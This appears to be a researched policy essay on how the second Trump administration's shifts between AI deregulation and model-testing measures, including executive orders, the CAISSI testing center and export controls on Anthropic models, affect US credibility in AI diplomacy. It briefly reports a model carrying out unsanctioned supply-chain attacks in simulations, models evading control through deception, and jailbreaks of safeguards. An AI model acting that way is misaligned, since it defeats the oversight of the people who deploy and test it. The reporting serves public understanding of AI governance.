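# The Trump administration's shifts between AI deregulation and AI safety measures, and their effect on US credibility in AI diplomacy

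## What does it mean for a government's warning about AI to be credible?

Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's second administration has moved back and forth over whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs federal safeguards. In its first year it withdrew much of the AI safety policy it had inherited. In spring 2026 it turned toward testing the most advanced models. In September Trump rejected regulation again, and on September 29 he signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with six AI companies. Throughout this period, American officials have discussed AI's dangers with allies and with China. Credibility, the degree to which others believe a government's warning, promise or threat, partly determines what those talks can achieve.

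A government's warning about AI is a claim that advanced AI poses a serious shared danger. This is different from a promise to act, such as by keeping a safety rule in force, and from the capacity to carry out that promise, which for AI depends mostly on whether Washington can make private companies comply. A foreign ministry can accept any one of these and doubt the others, so an American reversal need not damage confidence in all three equally. A president who scraps a safety rule ends a promise, but that is at most indirect evidence about whether the danger is real.

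### What the warnings are about

The warnings are about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Governments can already see people misusing AI for cyberattacks. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). For biological weapons, governments have to rely more on tests of what a model would help someone do. The AI Security Institute, Britain's main testing body, spent two years on such tests, in biology, chemistry and other areas, before it published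 its first overview, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Loss of control is mostly a forecast. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), pointed to AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Some smaller observations point in the same direction. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than the company's earlier models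 had.

It takes more trust to accept a warning about losing control of AI than one about cyberattacks. A government can count the attacks on its own ministries, but it can't count failures of systems that nobody has built yet, so it has to rely on its opinion of the forecasters and of the evidence they have had access to.

### Who gets to see the models

Most of the companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, are American. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only with the company's consent, so other governments depend on American sources for much of what they know about the newest systems. The main way for any government to examine these systems itself is pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the public can use it.

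The American body that does this work is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) presented as a transformation of the old institute. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which describes a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI had made with the center. The words "Super Intelligence" come from an order that Trump issued in September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the order directed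 agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", a word that developers usually keep for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In official American usage it now means AI of any kind, so the term "SI systems" in a federal document doesn't indicate how capable the systems are.

The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits it to unclassified evaluations and directs it to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but does not list loss of control. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over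 versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

The US center for AI safety is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center had no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report also found that the center had stopped publishing its research, although NIST has since listed a draft guide to evaluation methods, open for comment until February 2027, and an item on a Chinese model released in August. But Congress had been asking since August why reports on how safely certain systems performed were no longer being published, and those are the reports a foreign government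 would most want to read.

Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in November 2023 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tests leading models before and after launch. Its research covers the questions missing from the American center's list: how to oversee a system that does not fully share its developers' aims, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. The institute does not certify anything. When the testing program was new, techUK (2024), a British trade association, noted that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

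Even this institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Most governments are less well equipped than Britain.

Foreign governments have to take somebody's word for what the newest closed models can do, but only for a period that can be roughly measured. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone with the skill and computing power can test those models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A capable foreign government can therefore check an American warning about cyberattacks for itself after about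 half a year. Until then, when the warning is most useful, it has to rely on what others tell it.

### Believing one thing and doubting another

Britain shows that a government can believe a warning about AI and still have reason to doubt an American promise. Burnham has called the approach of self-improving AI a "dangerous tipping point", in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two months earlier, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason it gave as "because they're American companies". The administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count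 17 days between the first report of the request and the restoration of access, and conclude that the institute can no longer take that access for granted. The episode gave British officials grounds to discount an American assurance about future access, but no grounds to think AI any less dangerous. Burnham's alarm drew on his own institute's advice and on talks with company leaders, so it is little evidence of whether he would have believed the same warning from Washington.

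Other countries may believe a government's promise but doubt its capacity to keep it. A foreign government might accept that Trump wants the signatories of the White House Accord to honor it, and still ask how he would find out if one of them did not. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November, ABC News noted, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A testing center with $10 million a year and an acting director does little to resolve that doubt.

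A foreign government can also trust American competence and doubt the warning. The center tests American models and assesses those of "adversaries" for security flaws and hidden malicious behavior. Its mission also includes opposing foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome and securing, in NIST's words, "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A ministry in a third country that reads the center's assessment of a Chinese model might consider the testers competent and still wonder whether the assessment is a safety finding or a sales argument. The ministry can have the tests repeated if the model is open, but not if it is an unreleased American model.

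### How long an American commitment lasts

A promise's credibility depends partly on how hard it would be to undo, and Washington's policy instruments differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed.

A statute is the most durable kind of policy because a president cannot repeal it without Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 is an AI-related example, though its subject is very different from frontier model testing. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

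An agency rule is a regulation that a department issues under powers from Congress. To change or repeal a final rule, a new administration must go through rulemaking again, according to *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* (Carey, 2016), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments, consider them and publish the result, which in most cases cannot take effect for at least 30 days. The Congressional Research Service also describes a shortcut, the Congressional Review Act, by which a new president and Congress may overturn a rule faster. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* covers another, which lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause".

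An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it needs a basis in the Constitution or in a statute. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) calls such orders "impermanent" unless Congress acts, because the president who signed one, or any successor, can revoke it. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. An order that remains in force may also fail to achieve its purpose. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order as a step toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open in 2024.

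A further weakness of executive orders on AI is that they can bind agencies while leaving companies free. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered", but participation is voluntary. Developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not read the terms.

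A voluntary commitment, such as the White House Accord or the testing center's agreements, ranks below an executive order because it is easier to end. The company can stop cooperating, or the government can stop asking, without any change in law. Such commitments still sometimes outlast an administration. The center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, under President Joe Biden, and survived the change of president, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the center had renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities.

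A presidential statement does not bind anyone. On December 4, 2026, in remarks quoted by Giella, Trump said of superintelligence, "Sometimes it might be too super", and added that some care was in order. Taken alone, this is what signaling theorists call cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker whether it is true or false. Its opposite is a costly signal, an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said.

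The testing agreements of May 2026, the June order and the September accord are all among the weaker instruments. A foreign government can see this without judging whether Trump is sincere.

### Inconsistency and lost credibility

The question is whether Washington's shifts on AI have made other governments less willing to believe American warnings or rely on American promises. American orders, agreements, budgets and speeches can show whether US policy has been inconsistent, but whether the United States has lost credibility depends on what people in Beijing, London or Brussels believe, so that evidence has to come from them. They might say that they trust Washington less, demand proof where they used to accept an assurance, or begin hedging, which means reducing their dependence on a partner without breaking with it.

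Another government's conduct could have several explanations. It may build its own AI testing body because it doubts the United States, or because it wants the expertise anyway. It may also have distrusted American motives long before 2025. And a reputation, meaning what others expect of a government based on its past conduct, may apply to one president, one subject or the country as a whole.

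## What did the administration undo in 2025?

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the main federal policy on the dangers of advanced AI was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its definition covered misuse, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. It also covered loss of control, in which a model could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

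Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the national defense, to make companies report to the government on such models. Companies did not need permission to train or release one. They were to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from attackers, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports were to include whatever a company had found about biological weapons, software exploits and the model's ability to copy itself.

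Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters and their locations. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their machines.

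In the order, the United States also promised other governments that it would seek to promote AI safety principles and actions "with other nations, including our competitors".

### Trump's first week

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked order 14110, Biden's order on AI, through order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14148 canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order takes up one line of the list in order 14148. Trump's stated reasons for the rescissions were diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, and he did not mention AI. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties, but foreign officials could not tell from it whether Trump thought Biden had been wrong about the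 danger.

Three days later Trump signed order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that got in the way of the new policy. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order put no duties on developers, and the word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order.

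Part of the earlier legal basis remained. Biden had based his cloud-computing measures on a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks, and in March 2025 Trump told Congress that this emergency was still in effect.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told other governments about the change directly in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He later added that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that established companies were often the ones asking for safety rules, so governments should check whom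 those rules would benefit. He said the United States wanted partners, but it "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies.

Vance did warn that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that countries that bought their cheap technology would regret it. The danger he described depends on who has the technology, but one of the examples in Biden's order, a model that deceives the people overseeing it, would be dangerous whoever owned it.

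The United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. The text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China. Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained its decision, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes their different reasons. A British spokesperson had complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security, while the Americans had reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

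The refusal to sign is weak evidence that Washington had stopped worrying about AI, because the statement committed its signatories to so little on safety. They commended the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments those summits had produced, and focused mostly on access, jobs and sustainability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Vance was also not alone in shifting the focus away from safety. CSIS noted that French President Emmanuel Macron had emphasized optimism over risk, and that Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its institute days after the summit. Vance was blunter than the others, and he was speaking for the country where most frontier developers are based.

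### Rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies kept many of the safeguards on their own use of AI. In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, replaced one of the two Biden-era memoranda with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It set rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as critical infrastructure or people's rights, health, or access to housing or credit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it. The agency must then keep monitoring the system, ensure that people can intervene, and offer those affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. It must stop using any system that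 does not meet these requirements.

The requirements have sizable exceptions. They do not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or small pilot projects that meet certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency generally has to publish a summary of the waiver. Agencies had a year to document that they were following the rules, so in March 2026 the deadline was still a few weeks away.

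The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the single high-impact category replaced several levels of risk. MeriTalk found that the memorandum "closely follows" the Biden administration's guidance. One possible reason is that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to issue such a memorandum. These rules protect people who deal with the US government, but they do not cover what a company must do before it releases a frontier model, which matters more to other countries.

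### The testing center

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 but kept the institution and its testing work. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out the renamed center's present mission, which ranges from voluntary testing to opposing foreign regulation.

Lutnick said that for too long, people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". This matters for US credibility because foreign officials who had accepted the Biden administration's security arguments for AI rules were now hearing from an American cabinet member that some of those arguments were a pretext. But in the same statement, the department kept the center working on cyber, biological and chemical risks, so Lutnick had not withdrawn the American warning about misuse. The department did not mention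 self-replication or the evasion of human control, both of which Biden's order had named.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing work, which the center expanded in 2026, but Carvao's better fits the center's role abroad, because it now had instructions to argue against other countries' rules.

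### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the administration released the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The administration wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan proposed repealing federal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

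The plan also covered AI's dangers in much more detail than the January orders did. According to the plan, the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of biological and other weapons. Because the United States led in AI, the risks in American models were probably a preview of what its adversaries would soon have. The administration therefore recommended that the testing center work with developers and other agencies to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and that the government recruit leading AI researchers to help. It also wanted agencies' plans for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI failures.

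The plan addressed loss of control less directly. The administration acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed a research program on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. It justified the program on military grounds, saying that an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake. That is a real safety concern, but it is narrower than the possibility that a model could evade its overseers.

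People who wanted stronger safeguards liked parts of the plan. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the sections on weapons risks, interpretability and the center's work on standards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight. But these were recommendations, and a company could decline to have its model evaluated without breaking any rule. The administration was more willing to impose requirements in biology. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding be required to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation".

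The plan's foreign policy departed clearly from Biden's, which had at least promised to promote safety among competitors. The administration complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 had favored burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. American diplomats were to argue for rules that promoted innovation and to "counter authoritarian influence", including China's, in these bodies. They were also to help sell American AI, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance.

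### The order against state laws

In its July plan, the administration wanted to keep federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules, but said Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Trump went further in Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

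A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used lawsuits and federal funding to put pressure on states. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

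Trump's main example in the December order was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he argued might force models to produce false results. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. Disclosure had been the core of Biden's order. With the federal requirement gone, states were the most likely source of a new one, but the December order put some of their laws at risk.

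The order left room for a federal replacement. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and he told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was supposed to leave in place otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, and states' own use of AI. None of these steps imposed a federal safety duty on developers at the time.

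### The reasons, and what critics expected

The administration's most consistent reason was competition. In the December order Trump described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and the plan's measures on exports and foreign influence were aimed largely at China. A government can hold this view and still take AI's dangers seriously, since it might want a powerful technology first because it fears what a rival might do with it. The argument about cost is also compatible with concern about safety, because Trump and Vance were objecting to particular remedies. Trump wrote that a patchwork of state laws was especially hard on start-ups, and Vance suspected large companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

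Much of the administration's distrust of Biden's aims concerned speech and identity. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vance complained in Paris about image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black. Even Lutnick's remark about national security was partly a complaint about censorship. To a foreign ministry, much of the 2025 rollback would have looked like an American quarrel over diversity and misinformation, which has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

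In early 2025, critics and reporters mostly saw a growing division over regulation. The Associated Press (2025) described a "widening, three-way rift" between a hands-off United States, a stricter Europe and a China that was expanding AI through state-backed companies. CSIS expected Washington to work with partners on its own terms and forcefully resist any attempt to obstruct it. It also reported that some European officials were disappointed enough by the Paris summit's results to consider asking for no more summits. Supporters of the new policy saw the break as an achievement. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution. How much to regulate AI was a more pressing question than whether other governments would believe American warnings about the technology itself, because Washington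 was giving so few.

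## Why did Washington turn to testing AI models in spring 2026?

American officials began warning about AI again in April 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided not to release its newest one to the public. On April 7 it announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model only to large technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar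 tools. These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, but outsiders could check some of them because the company published technical details of some flaws that developers had already patched.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to discuss the cyber risks of Anthropic's model. The first reports relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Canadian finance officials discussed the model with their country's banks that Friday, though they may have been responding to Anthropic's alarm rather than Washington's.

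On April 17 Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive" and said they covered the balance between innovation and safety. Asked about the meeting, Trump told reporters, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). But in a Fox News interview that spring he said "there should be regulations on AI".

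Bessent was more explicit in remarks that NPR broadcast in mid-May, while Trump was in Beijing. He spoke of "a very important calculus here between innovation and safety" and promised that the government would "make sure that things stay safe". In *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, Kyle Chan, a China and technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Shivaram that safety "had become a bad word" and that its return was "a dramatic reversal from just a year ago".

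Chan's description is more accurate about the language than about the danger itself. The July 2025 action plan had already named AI-assisted cyberattacks as a possible near-term risk. By May 2026, Bessent was describing a "step change in the power of one large language model" that had already happened, and he expected the same from other companies, according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. However, he was still talking about hacking, not loss of control.

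### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Bessent passed on Anthropic's warning, the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. It did so in February because Anthropic had refused to drop safety restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. The same article predicted that any deal on Mythos would go through civilian agencies and exclude the Pentagon. The legal dispute was still going on in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

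Hostility toward Anthropic may also have affected who was chosen to lead the testing center. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official confirmed the change. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote that the department had ousted Burns after four days and that many people blamed hostility toward Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). The evidence for that motive is much weaker than the evidence for the replacement, because Khanna was reporting what other people believed.

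### From the May draft to the June order

In early May The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight. The order would create a working group of technology executives and officials, who might propose a formal government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. It also cited reports that Trump officials had been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state AI safety bills. The White House called any talk of an order speculative. The testing center signed three new agreements with developers the same month, which was firmer evidence of a change.

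Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it and didn't want to threaten the American lead over China. Press accounts also describe a role for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had first indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing, then told Trump he feared it would turn into licensing in practice.

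The order that Trump signed on June 2 was close to the one he had shelved, and it kept the plan for testing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences. Trump cut the government's early access to a model from as much as 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and he added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge had to consult.

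Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computers. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to strengthen federal systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. He also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the classified test of frontier models' hacking ability and the voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model counted as "covered", let the government examine it, and help choose which trusted partners would get it early.

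In the order, the 30-day period comes before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports described it as a review before public release, but the framework sets no date for public release. A participating company might choose to wait for the government's results, but the government cannot make it wait. Trump added that the section should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

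Biden's order differs from Trump's on nearly every point except the power to stop a release, which neither president claimed.

| | Biden's order 14110 | Trump's order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ on mainly biological data | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| Who draws the line | Commerce Secretary | Director of the National Security Agency |
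| Dangers | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Hacking |
| Who tests | Companies, which report their results | Federal agencies |
| Duty on companies | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

Trump invited companies to hand over their models, whereas Biden had required information about them. Access to a model is more useful to a tester than a company's report about it, but Trump's approach depends on companies agreeing to provide that access. The order he signed places no requirements on developers, although in May Mike Masnick of the technology site TechDirt, quoted in The Week's *The White House’s policy pivot*, thought Trump's plan was more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's.

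The closer precedent, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out, is the voluntary testing that the center had been doing since the Biden years. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the June order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation", but the center had already signed its May agreements by then. The order newly gave the intelligence and security agencies a leading role, and it covered a much narrower set of dangers than Biden's did. That narrow focus is the best evidence in the text that Mythos prompted the order. Trump set up a test for the one ability that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back, though he did not name the model.

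In a social media post cited in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the executive order as a matter of cyber defense and American leadership.

### The export controls of June 12

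On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the next day Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This was much more than Trump had asked for.

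Late on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

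Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Unnamed officials gave Axios a somewhat different account in *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned Bessent the day before to warn that people could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. One official said Anthropic had known this could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

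Some of the officials' complaints were about attitude. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said that if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof, the answer might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

The technical case against Fable 5 looks weak, though most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later reviewed Amazon's report, in which Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in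 that result, but if it is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the controls took away.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce regularly uses such private letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questioned whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025. In July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

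Politico's June 15 article *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (Bordelon, Miller and Haslett, 2026) explains why people in the industry felt misled. They had understood the June 2 order as a promise that companies could keep releasing models without permission, and ten days later a company needed a license. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute concluded that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought a licensing system would at least be predictable and called this "more of a beauty contest". An anonymous administration official said the controls might still be consistent with the order if they ended quickly. If they lasted, every new model would in effect need the government's permission.

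The order remained in force. Under its licensing clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize licenses, but the clause does not restrict the use of export law, which Lutnick was relying on. The framework did not exist yet, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have failed to "honor" the order, as officials told Axios it had. Although the order's wording did not rule out Lutnick's action, companies had relied on what they took to be Trump's assurance about how his government would behave, and a foreign ministry reading the same order would probably have made the same mistake.

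### Companies ask for rules

Two weeks later the administration intervened again, pressing OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners the government had approved. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

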